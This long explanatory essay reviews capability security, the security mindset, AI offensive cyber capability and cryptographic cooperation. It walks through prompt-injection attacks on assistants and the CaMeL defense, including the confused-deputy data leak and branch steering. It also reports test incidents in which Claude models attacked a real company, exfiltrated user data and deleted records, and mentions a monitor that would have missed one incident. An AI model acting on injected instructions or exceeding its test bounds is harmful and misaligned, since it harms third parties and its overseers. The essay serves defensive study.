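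The authors would repeat this at every level of design, from whole computers to the small functions inside a program. They compare the result to a fractal. If you divide a red square into nine equal parts, remove one, and keep repeating this with each remaining part, (8/9)ⁿ of the original area is left after *n* levels. This fraction approaches zero as *n* grows.

Real systems do not get that far because they contain *legacy* code, older software that engineers cannot rebuild. One example is DarpaBrowser, a web browser that ran on a desktop system written in E. Capabilities could confine its legacy components but could not make the components themselves secure.

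A simple formula illustrates the effect. It is not from the book, whose authors say they have no idea how to quantify these areas. Suppose that at every level engineers remove a share *r* of the remaining risk, while a share *s* is legacy code that they cannot improve. They can work on the rest at the next level. The risk left after *n* levels is then

Rₙ = s + (1 − r − s) × Rₙ₋₁, with R₀ = 1.

After many levels, the risk stops falling at *s*/(*r* + *s*). The table uses *r* = 1/9.

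| Levels | No legacy code | s = 0.01 | s = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 56% | 64% |
| 10 | 31% | 33% | 54% |
| 20 | 9% | 15% | 50% |
| No limit | 0% | 8% | 50% |

If even 1% of the code at each level is legacy code, it eventually matters more than any further redesign. An intelligent attacker will look for the squares that are still red, and one of them may contain the most valuable resource, so the percentages are not chances of a break-in. A smaller attack surface limits what most failures can damage, but it does not make the remaining flaws harder to exploit.

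### Why don't firms switch?

"Gaming the Future" attributes insecure software to incentives, as well as to the attachment to established methods that Peterson and colleagues described in 2017. A new company needs features and customers more than it needs security, and it can hire people who already know the usual methods. Attackers mostly ignore it because there are bigger targets. If it becomes a big target, it can afford to manage its insecurity without fixing it.

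The authors describe this environment as not "hostile enough" to reward secure design. AI is making it more hostile. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects. Stronger attacks would harm insecure companies earlier, but the authors fear these attacks could also destroy much of the software society depends on before replacements are ready.

Fisher and colleagues list more practical obstacles. Writing proofs delays products, and few engineers can do it. A 2006 study put the number of experts in formal methods at fewer than 5,000 worldwide. Software companies have also rarely had to pay for the harm caused by flaws in their products, and Fisher and colleagues think proofs might become a good investment if companies did.

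Speed is only a minor obstacle to using a verified kernel. In one standard test of how fast a kernel passes messages, seL4 took 227 processor cycles and a comparable unverified kernel took 206. The effort of building a small verified kernel is also manageable. Klein and colleagues estimated in 2009 that a second one would take eight person-years, including the proof, or about twice the effort they expected from conventional development. But Fisher and colleagues thought that verifying all software this thoroughly was well beyond current capabilities, so any transition has to leave most old code in use.

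### Replacing software from within

"Gaming the Future" proposes confining the old code. Capsicum adds capabilities to a restricted form of the Unix operating system. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and its partners, builds capabilities into hardware, where they can stop a program from reading or writing outside the memory it has permission to use. Miller joined the JavaScript standards committee in 2007 to make the language safer. SES, a secure version of JavaScript, can still run much existing code.

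Boeing's engineers took a similar approach with Little Bird, first moving its old mission software, unchanged, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into separate compartments and rewrite the most critical parts. The camera software stayed in its Linux compartment, where the red team could wreck it without endangering the flight.

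The authors hope that secure systems will spread through *genetic takeover*, a term borrowed from biology. The new system grows inside the old one and competes there until people no longer need the old one. Their precedent is the personal computer, which first complemented mainframes and later displaced most of them. They also compare the process to building codes that require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes whenever they renovate.

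These precedents are less encouraging than they look. People bought personal computers because they offered things mainframes did not, but customers can seldom see that a program is more secure. Building codes work because they are compulsory. Fisher and colleagues proposed a middle course in which military contracts would require proofs, and suppliers would then use the same skills for civilian products such as insulin pumps.

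#### Where are seL4 and CHERI in use?

By 2026, seL4 was used in specialized products. The Chinese carmaker NIO has put an seL4-based operating system in its ONVO L60. The system is part of a broader software family, SkyOS, which was running in cars from three brands by September 2025, according to ChinaEVHome's *NIO's SkyOS Awarded as Global NEV Innovation Technology* (2025). NIO says more than 600,000 vehicles have SkyOS, but only two of its variants use seL4, and many of the earlier cars shipped without those variants. Air traffic controllers use a voice system that runs on seL4. DARPA has applied tools from the helicopter project to satellites and self-driving military trucks.

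CHERI is at an earlier stage. *Gaming the Future* says it is "shipping in recent ARM chips", but the CHERI Research Centre describes Arm's Morello as a prototype given to companies and universities to evaluate. Manufacturers have since produced some commercial systems, and engineers are working on a standard for RISC-V, an open processor design. CHERIoT (2025), which adapts CHERI to small devices, released its first stable version in November 2025. In March 2026, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), by a co-founder of the chip's maker, SCI Semiconductor, announced the first physical chip of this kind. The company planned to begin mass production that year.

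Neither technology has begun to replace the software on ordinary computers. In late 2025, the developers of Sculpt, a general-purpose operating system for personal computers, released a version that runs on seL4. The seL4 Foundation describes this version as unofficial and experimental.

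## Is security a way of thinking or a way of building?

Object capabilities and proofs are ways of building software. Writers on AI safety also use the word "security" for a way of thinking, in which a designer assumes a system will fail under pressure and looks for the reason. The two often appear together, but they can lead to very different plans for AI.

A third meaning of security is protecting AI companies from spies and thieves, who may want a model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still run a model with bad goals. *How Security and Cryptography Can Aid AI Safety*, Duettmann's introduction to a series of posts, places information security for AI and the security mindset in separate parts of the series.

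### Thinking like an attacker

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized the term *security mindset*. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held a card for ordering the ants by mail. The friend was surprised that ants could be mailed, while Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address a customer wrote on the card.

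Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that imagining attacks is the easier half of the skill. His dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017) calls this half "ordinary paranoia". The deeper skill is to find an assumption that safety depends on and redesign the system so that the assumption no longer matters. The dialogue uses passwords as an example. An ordinary paranoid encrypts the password file and hides the key somewhere else, but the computer can still recover the passwords, so an intruder may be able to make it do so. A better designer stores only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. The passwords are then much safer even if someone steals the file.

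Yudkowsky also uses arithmetic to explain why testing is a poor substitute. A program that accepts 1,000 bytes has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input then has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of being one of them, and a computer testing a billion random inputs a second would never find one. But an attacker who understands the program can look for one directly, and so can any other process that searches for a particular result, such as an AI looking for the most effective way to reach a goal.

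Yudkowsky therefore asks what an AGI would do if it gained enormous power in a millisecond. If it would hurt people, only its weakness protects them, and adding barriers is like hiding more keys. He wants developers to instead build an AI that never searches for a harmful plan. In effect, its goals have to be right from the start, because a powerful system with the wrong goals would look for a way around whatever confined it.

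The capability tradition in which Miller works starts with untrusted components and gives each one so little access that its goals hardly matter. This is compatible with much of Yudkowsky's advice, since storing hashes is itself a change of architecture and he recommends that an AGI use only methods an operator has approved. But he would not accept confinement as the main protection against an AGI that would do harm if it could.

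In July 2023, Duettmann opened a Foresight workshop in San Francisco with a talk on information security, ways to prevent collusion, and parallels between the security and safety mindsets (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023, *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*). Her essay *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* cites the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects attackers to deliberately cause most of the severe failures that might later arise in AGI without an attack. If he is right, today's attacks give researchers an early look at alignment problems.

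The essay lists the principle of least authority among "useful mental frameworks" for AI safety. That undersells it, because a developer who thinks about least authority has protected nothing until software enforces it.

### A payment with hidden instructions

Suppose Omar has a language-model assistant that can read his email and send money. He asks it to pay the plumber's latest invoice. The email containing the invoice also includes, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to send 900 dollars to another account. This is a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker plants where a model will read it and may follow it. The model receives Omar's request and the email as one stream of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part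 of its input while ignoring those in another.

A developer might add a filter that catches 99% of such messages. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 500 has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%, chance of getting at least one through. Someone with the security mindset would reject this design because it depends on winning a contest against the attacker, but the mindset does not provide a replacement. Giving the assistant the right goals, as Yudkowsky demands, would not be enough here, since an assistant devoted to Omar could still mistake the hidden text for his wishes.

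A capability designer would separate reading from paying. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed doing this with two language models. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the idea into a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL would handle Omar's request as follows.

1. A *privileged* model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the amount and account number, and sends the payment.
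2. A *quarantined* model reads the email and supplies the amount and account number. It cannot send money or use any other tool.
3. The software that runs the program labels both values as coming from an email.
4. Before paying, this software checks the labels against a policy. Depending on the policy, it makes the payment, refuses, or asks Omar.

The instruction to send 900 dollars fails because the program contains no such step and nothing in the email can add one. But the email can still supply a false account number, which only the policy in step 4 can stop. Willison had missed this weakness in the original proposal.

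Choosing a policy is difficult. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a strict example that forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. This would block the false account number, but it would also block an honest bill unless Omar typed in the details himself. A looser policy might allow payments to any account that Omar has paid before. The honest bill would then go through, but so would a $2,000 bill from a plumber who did $200 worth of work.

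*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) makes the guarantee more exact. If a value passes a check that it is trusted, no change to the untrusted text could have altered it. The proof covers only the values that someone thought to check. In one of the paper's examples, the policy checks an email's subject and body but not its recipient, so hidden text could still influence where the email goes.

Schneier (2025), the best-known advocate of the security mindset, said in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that CaMeL seemed like "an important advance", so he evidently does not object to an architectural approach.

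### CaMeL's results and costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, along with planted attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Krti Tallam and Emma Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL originally completed 67% of the tasks. A revised version of the DeepMind paper reports 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

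*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a much lower figure. In its tests, CaMeL let through none of 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the comparison, which may explain part of the gap. CaMeL's security results are more consistent across these tests than its usefulness results.

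CaMeL fails some tasks partly because the privileged model has to write its program before anyone has seen the data. If Omar says "do whatever the plumber's email asks", the steps are in the email, which the planner must not read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder version of this problem, in which agents operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner has to prepare for whatever might appear there, so an average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected agents.

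These agents were also vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*, in which an attacker triggers a step already in the plan instead of adding a new one. For example, if the plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can lead the agent to click it and land on a malicious site.

#### Teams of agents

A later result is more awkward for Foresight, whose strategy involves many agents making requests of one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents and protected each with CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages, and an orchestrator gave them their tasks. The researchers asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, and planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and the database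 reader kept to their plans. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the data out.

Capability designers have long known about this kind of failure. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy used the name "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its own authority. The messaging agent fits that description because it was authorized to send email but did so for the wrong party.

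Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and outside data through separate channels. They then tested five models on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks on each model in each setup. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
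| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, resisted nearly every attack without CaMeL, so adding it helped them little on this benchmark. The benchmark's attacks may simply have been too weak. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large study in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model they tried.

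On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points, so this architecture may reduce performance less as models improve. But the fix works only if the agents keep instructions and data apart whenever they pass on a request, which is easier for one company to arrange than for a market of strangers.

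### Is machine learning like computer security?

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope denies that intuitions from computer security are a good guide to alignment. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he points out that reordering the steps of a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it, and argues that machine learning tolerates this kind of change far better.

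Pope's more important argument is that the training process, unlike an attacker, is not trying to defeat the developers. Attackers will study a security product that blocks 99% of new attacks and soon get through almost every time. But if a training method gives an AI good values 99% of the time, it should keep working about as well. Pope also thinks an AI with good values need not be immune to every possible manipulation. Enough pain or exhaustion could make any moral person act badly, but moral people try to avoid such situations, and an AI could do the same.

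A 1% failure rate may still be too high if many developers use the method. If 100 of them each train one AI, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad AI is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That risk matters more if one such AI could be fatal, as Yudkowsky thinks, than if secure software and rival systems would contain it, as Foresight hopes.

Pope accepts that users attack models after release, as Omar's attacker does, and that a misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. Defenders of the mindset reply that developers have to choose what to train for before they know what kind of AI they will get, so they need to be suspicious from the start. Both sides want to avoid creating a hostile AI, but they disagree about how easily ordinary training would create one, and analogies with passwords cannot settle that.

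In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), Schneier criticized a related habit, warning of "a certain blindness that comes from worst-case thinking". A designer who can always imagine a disaster may stop asking how likely it is. This objection is weaker for prompt injection, because attackers search for the worst case.

### Harm through permitted access

Architecture has a different weakness. It cannot stop harm done with properly granted access. Suppose Omar asks his assistant where to invest his savings, it recommends a terrible fund, and he transfers the money himself. The assistant needed no access to his account, and no policy on payments would have flagged the transfer.

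An outsider can exploit the same gap. Tallam and her co-author describe a document with a hidden instruction to forward the file to an outside address. An assistant that summarizes the document may repeat the instruction, and the user may follow it. The two researchers propose scanning the assistant's answers for suspicious instructions, but this is again a filter that a persistent attacker can learn to evade.

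Approval requests do not solve the problem either. Willison notes that people who are repeatedly asked to approve actions may start saying yes to everything. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and they also acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the policies.

CaMeL also assumes that the privileged model is trying to do what the user asked, so it protects Omar much better from strangers than from his own assistant. If the model had bad goals, a policy could stop it from paying an unknown account, but it could still pay the plumber twice or leave out an important bill.

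The principle of least authority helps most when the task is narrow. Sorting a guest list requires access to one file, but managing someone's finances requires access to most of their money, and running a company requires the power to hire people and sign contracts. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper on making agents safer by deliberately preventing them from "solving arbitrary tasks". But many customers want agents because they can take on almost any task. As people hand over more of their affairs, an agent can do more harm within its permissions, so its goals matter more.

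## Does AI help attackers or defenders of software more?

Foresight's plan works only if secure software arrives in time. *Gaming the Future* says that AI capable of a coordinated attack on the world's computers already exists. The book expresses hope that people can still replace weak systems before anyone launches such an attack, but warns that humanity might go extinct first. This hope rests partly on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Criminals use it on one organization at a time and do obvious damage, so each victim has a reason to rebuild while the rest of the world still functions. But victims can rebuild securely only if somebody sells a secure alternative.

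### The Cyber Grand Challenge

*Gaming the Future* cites DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge as evidence that the dangerous kind of AI already existed. The book dates the contest to 2018, but the final took place in August 2016. Seven machines competed without human help. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair its own copies and exploit its opponents' copies. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million.

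The contest showed that a machine could discover and exploit unknown flaws by itself. But the organizers had written the programs for it, and ran them on an operating system that offered only seven basic services, where ordinary systems offer hundreds. Later that week, Mayhem came last in a contest against human hackers. The machines also earned points for defending themselves, so the result is equally good evidence for automated defense. In 2022 it was weak support for the claim that AI could attack many kinds of real systems at once.

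### What can AI attackers do now?

Much stronger evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The paper describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, no weak path for models to find. AISI gave each model a single goal, to gain administrator control of the research department's Windows computers, and no hints about how to do it.

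GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months building the network. No model had completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

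*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to the attack. One standard Windows defense was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. However, the network had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that make many real networks easier to enter.

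The security company Irregular measured a similar jump on a separate set of tests. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Gaming the Future* argues that civilization has survived so far partly because a coordinated attack needs a lot of skilled human attention. At $168 each, attacks on 1,000 networks would cost $168,000 in computing. A real campaign would cost more, because the networks would differ, some attempts would fail and defenders would react. These tests also don't measure whether AI could attack thousands of organizations at once without being stopped. The book's claim was premature in 2022 but is much closer to being true now.

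### When a test reaches the real world

Models have also broken into real systems that nobody meant them to attack. In September 2026, Anthropic analyzed four such incidents, which involved seven test runs of its Claude models. Each model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

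Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. That supports the capability designers' view that removing a connection is safer than telling a system not to use it. For example, when researchers reran parts of Claude Mythos 5's test with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly carried on as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the same situation, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

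But the incidents also show the risk of relying on boundaries. Security specialists built these tests and still left a connection open, and AISI's router had a similar mistake. A proof about a kernel cannot prevent an administrator from connecting a network that should have stayed separate. Anthropic concludes that isolation is only one layer of protection, and that a model should behave well when other layers fail. Monitoring can fail too, and one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the systems were simulated.

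### Can AI repair software as fast as it breaks it?

DARPA returned to automated defense with the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. This time the organizers planted flaws in real open-source software. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and repaired 11. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, and each task cost about $152.

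*BountyBench* (Zhang et al., 2025) compared attack and defense more directly by testing how well AI agents could exploit and repair specific flaws. It used 25 real software systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid the finders between $10 and $30,485.

| Agent | Exploited | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 60% |

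Two of these agents were much better at defense, and the third was slightly better at attack. All of them were poor at finding new flaws without help. The models are now more than a year old, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that the software around a model could shift the advantage to either attack or defense.

Defenders have since used stronger models on a large scale. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and the program eventually grew to about 200 organizations. By late May, the participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Linux kernel developers fixed more than 1,000 flaws in October.

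However, both contests end when a repair passes its tests, and defenders still have to install it. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks this gives attackers an advantage. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarizes his argument. An attacker's program either gets in or doesn't, which gives an AI a clear signal to learn from, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Defenders work on live systems, where a bad repair can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

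### What do the new proofs cover?

Formal proof offers a way out of this race, but it has been very labor-intensive. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that it worked with a partner, Theorem, on a project in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first repaired bugs it had found.

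AI is well suited to writing proofs because a small, trusted program checks the result. If a model invents a nonsensical proof, it does little harm, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected proofs to become much cheaper for this reason.

The new proofs are narrower than seL4's, though, because they cover particular security properties, not everything a program is supposed to do. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, as long as they run as a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time).

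The proof establishes far more than testing could, because it covers every input within the limit. It does not cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or other programs that use the library in ways the test programs do not. It also does not show that the library gives correct answers. A library for displaying medical scans could satisfy such a proof and still swap left and right. The comparison with 20 person-years therefore shows that useful, limited proofs now take much less effort, but not that Claude could verify 123 kernels as thoroughly as people verified seL4.

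*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests first verifying widely used codebases of fewer than 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified versions, and recommends quicker measures for larger codebases. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* is more optimistic, and argues that proof could eventually mean security no longer depends on patching flaws before attackers exploit them. Galois sells verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for any software whose users install the verified version.

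### The race to patch

Much of the harm from hacking involves flaws that developers have already fixed, on computers whose owners have not yet installed the fix. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Turning that information into a working attack used to take weeks of work by scarce experts. In 2020, the security company Mandiant analyzed 25 such flaws and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

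Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much Anthropic's models speed up turning published software fixes into attacks. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. The model produced its first working attack in just under an hour and eight within about 12 hours. Half of these fixes had been public for 19 days or more before Firefox released a version containing them.

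The researchers also tried 21 Windows fixes without giving the model Microsoft's source code. The model again produced eight working attacks, at about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organization's computers, and forces a restart only on day 11. A real attacker would still have to find targets, reach them and avoid detection, and the Firefox tests used only the browser's JavaScript component.

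If attackers can turn a fix into an attack within hours, every flaw that defenders repair becomes more dangerous for anyone who is slow to update. AI can therefore make a well-maintained phone safer and a neglected factory controller less safe, even if the companies responsible for them use AI only for defense. Xiao and colleagues expect industrial controls, medical devices and internet-connected appliances to become more exposed, since many of them can be updated only at fixed times or depend on a manufacturer that controls their software, and some devices never receive updates.

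### How long is the defenders' head start?

AI companies can give defenders time by letting them use a new model first. That advantage shrinks when somebody releases an equally capable *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, modify and run without the original safeguards.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's index. Two closed models, GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April, scored 157 and 162. The best closed models had reached 171. Epoch warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

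This figure probably overstates the head start. Epoch counted back from October, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) was already covering GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so attackers may have waited only four or five months for skills of this level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag between release dates at four to seven months for two earlier open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the lag in general ability was only 93 days on 3 December.

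The software around a model can also make up for a weaker model. When the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a network, only Claude Mythos finished, but adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap, according to Constantin (2026) in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*.

#### A worked example

Suppose a new closed model appears on day 0. Defenders use it to find a flaw in code that a browser, a company's server and a hospital scanner all share, and they publish a fix on day 40. The browser's users receive it 19 days later, the company installs it after 60 days, and the hospital waits until its yearly maintenance on day 300.

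The table shows how many days each system stays exposed. In the first two cases, attackers must wait for an open-weight model as good as the new closed one, which arrives after either 195 or 93 days. In the third, they already have a model that can build an attack as soon as they see the fix.

| System | Fix installed | Lag of 195 days | Lag of 93 days | Existing model is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
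| Browser | Day 59 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Company server | Day 100 | 0 | 7 | 60 |
| Hospital scanner | Day 300 | 105 | 207 | 260 |

The company has 95 days to spare with the longer lag but is a week late with the shorter one. No plausible lag is long enough to protect the scanner, and a device that never gets the fix stays exposed for as long as it is in use.

The last column is already realistic for some flaws. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 per attack. Epoch's researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. The lag therefore helps mainly with flaws that are too difficult for the open models available at the time. It also doesn't protect against a government with its own advanced models, or against criminals who buy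 illegal access to closed ones.

### Is "security first" a matter of timing?

In September and again in early November, British officials described record numbers of fixes without a matching rise in attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that by 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency partly blamed cheap open models and said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers were mostly exploiting long-neglected weaknesses more quickly, so ordinary maintenance would still have stopped many of them.

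The security of software that relies on patching depends almost entirely on timing. Defenders who act quickly can gain more from AI than attackers do, but they have to repeat the effort with each new model. For now, attackers have the advantage against everyone who updates slowly, including many hospitals, factories and utilities.

Proofs and strict limits on access last longer, because defenders do not have to redo them for each new model. This is the best argument for Foresight's approach, and it is stronger than it was in 2022 because proofs have become easier to produce. But people still have to install the proved software and configure it correctly before a serious attack. The hope expressed in the book that they will do so looks reasonable for browsers and phones, but much less so for equipment that stays in service for decades. If that equipment never receives the new code, its owners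 may have to disconnect or replace it.

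## What can cryptography add to cooperation between people and AIs?

Secure software makes it safer to refuse a deal, but it does not help two strangers make one. The AI chapter of *Gaming the Future*, the Foresight Institute's online book, names three obstacles to making deals: finding a partner, agreeing on terms, and ensuring that everyone keeps their promises. AI assistants could search and negotiate on people's behalf. The chapter proposes using cryptography to enforce promises and to make deals possible without exposing secrets.

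### Promises that execute themselves

A smart contract can hold each party's payment until both have paid, so neither can take the other's money and disappear. Suppose Alice wants to swap one digital currency for another that Bob owns. Each sends the agreed amount to the contract, a program that both can read. If both amounts arrive by Friday, the program exchanges them. Otherwise, it returns whatever it received.

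Foresight Institute gives a more ambitious example, in which Alice and Bob have AI assistants with open code. Alice's assistant will transfer her work once Bob's work arrives, and Bob's assistant will release his work within an hour of receiving hers. Taken literally, these instructions produce a deadlock, because each assistant waits for the other to deliver first. A program that holds both pieces of work would solve this.

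But such a program can only check what its code can measure. It can confirm that a file arrived, but not that the research in it is any good. The authors acknowledge that no contract can cheaply cover every situation, and that people fill the gaps with shared norms, for example by refusing to hire someone who broke an earlier agreement. A smart contract runs without such norms, so hackers were able to take funds from The DAO by doing only what its code allowed.

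### Computing on hidden data

*Secure multiparty computation* lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without showing it to one another. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol run clinics and want to know how many of their patients in total reacted badly to a drug. Alice has 5 cases, Bob 12 and Carol 7. Each splits their number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part, and gives one to each of the others.

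| | Alice holds | Bob holds | Carol holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Alice's 5 | 40 | −52 | 17 |
| Parts of Bob's 12 | −8 | 31 | −11 |
| Parts of Carol's 7 | 20 | 3 | −16 |
| Sum | 52 | −18 | −10 |

They announce only the sums, which add up to the correct total of 24. However, Alice and Carol can subtract their own 12 cases from the total and learn Bob's number. Better cryptography would not prevent this, because they can work out his number from the total itself.

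The same method could help with negotiation. The book describes a possible AI mediator that would ask both sides to rate terms such as price and payment date, then suggest deals that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. People may not give honest ratings if the mediator could leak them. A multiparty computation could keep the ratings private, but it would be slow for a large model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems exchange large amounts of data over many rounds, and that their security relies on assumptions such as the parties not colluding.

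*Homomorphic encryption* lets one party compute on data it cannot read. A toy version encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Someone who sees only 8 and 31 can multiply them and again keep the remainder, which is 17. The owner of the secret key decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and keeping the remainder, which gives 8, the product of 2 and 4. Anyone could break a code with numbers this small, and it handles only multiplication. Fully homomorphic encryption handles both addition and multiplication, which together are enough to approximate everything a neural network does.

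#### Alice's encrypted network

In the book's main example, from the privacy researcher Andrew Trask, Alice owns a neural network, and Bob and Carol own data they do not want to hand over.

1. Alice encrypts her network and sends it to Bob with a public key, which lets him encrypt data but not decrypt anything.
2. Bob trains the encrypted network on his data and returns it.
3. Alice decrypts the network, encrypts it again with a different key, and sends it to Carol.
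4. Carol runs the network on her data. The results are still encrypted, so Alice has to decrypt them before she can share them.

This keeps Alice's network secret from Bob and Carol, and the raw data never leaves its owners' computers. But Alice can read the trained network in step 3, and networks can memorize parts of their training data, so she may be able to recover some of Bob's records. To prevent this, Bob would need another technique, such as *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect. Carol has a similar problem in step 4, because if she uses the network to diagnose her patients, Alice sees the diagnoses first.

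Alice also takes a risk because she cannot inspect Bob's data. He could train her network on junk or deliberately teach it to misbehave, and encryption would not prevent this.

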